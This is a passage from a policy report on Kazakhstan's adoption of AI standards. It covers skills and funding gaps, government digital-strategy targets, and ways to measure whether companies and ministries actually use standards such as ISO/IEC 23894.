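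Skills may take longer to improve than equipment. Huseyin Atakan Varol, dean of the School of Computing and Artificial Intelligence at Nazarbayev University, considers Kazakhstan one of the world's most progressive countries in financial uses of AI. But he says cooperation between industry, universities and government isn't fully working yet (Satubaldina, 2026, *Why Kazakhstan's AI Challenge Might Not Be Adoption, but Capability*). Kazakhstan ranks 10th globally for online government services and 115th for collaboration between universities and industry. Research spending is below 1% of the economy, and nearly all of it comes from the state.

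This matters for standards because the same few specialists would have to help companies apply them, audit the results and represent Kazakhstan in SC 42. Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Bets on AI to Power Its Next Growth Phase*, an unsigned analysis, makes a similar point about the AI Law, warning that the system would lose its credibility if audits were superficial. It also recommends that state purchases of AI have clear performance measures, end dates and continuous evaluation.

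### Are Kazakh organisations using the standards?

So far, the clearest activity has come from the authorities that write standards. The 2026 standardisation plan included AI among its priorities, and in October 2026 Kazakhstan approved further rules for using AI in production. These steps show that the state wants more standards, but they are not evidence that any company has changed anything because of the first seven.

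The government's wider plans could give the standards a use. On 26 August 2026 Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov approved the action plan for the Digital Qazaqstan strategy. *Can Kazakhstan's AI Strategy Deliver Both Growth and Smarter Governance?* (Birbayeva, 2026) describes targets that include teaching basic AI skills to at least 80% of graduates by 2029 and cutting the time needed to provide state services by at least 50%. The government also wants more AI in clinical decisions. These targets measure how widely and quickly the state introduces AI, so officials could meet all of them without using ISO/IEC 23894.

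The Caspian Post analysis notes that Kazakhstan has no single public scorecard for the results of its AI policy, and suggests that such a scorecard should include audited AI systems in the public sector. Sales and tenders would measure the standards' use more directly. KazStandard could publish how many copies of each standard it has sold and how many people have taken courses on them. Ministries could report how many of their AI tenders cite an ST RK number, and whether the winning suppliers had to prove they complied.
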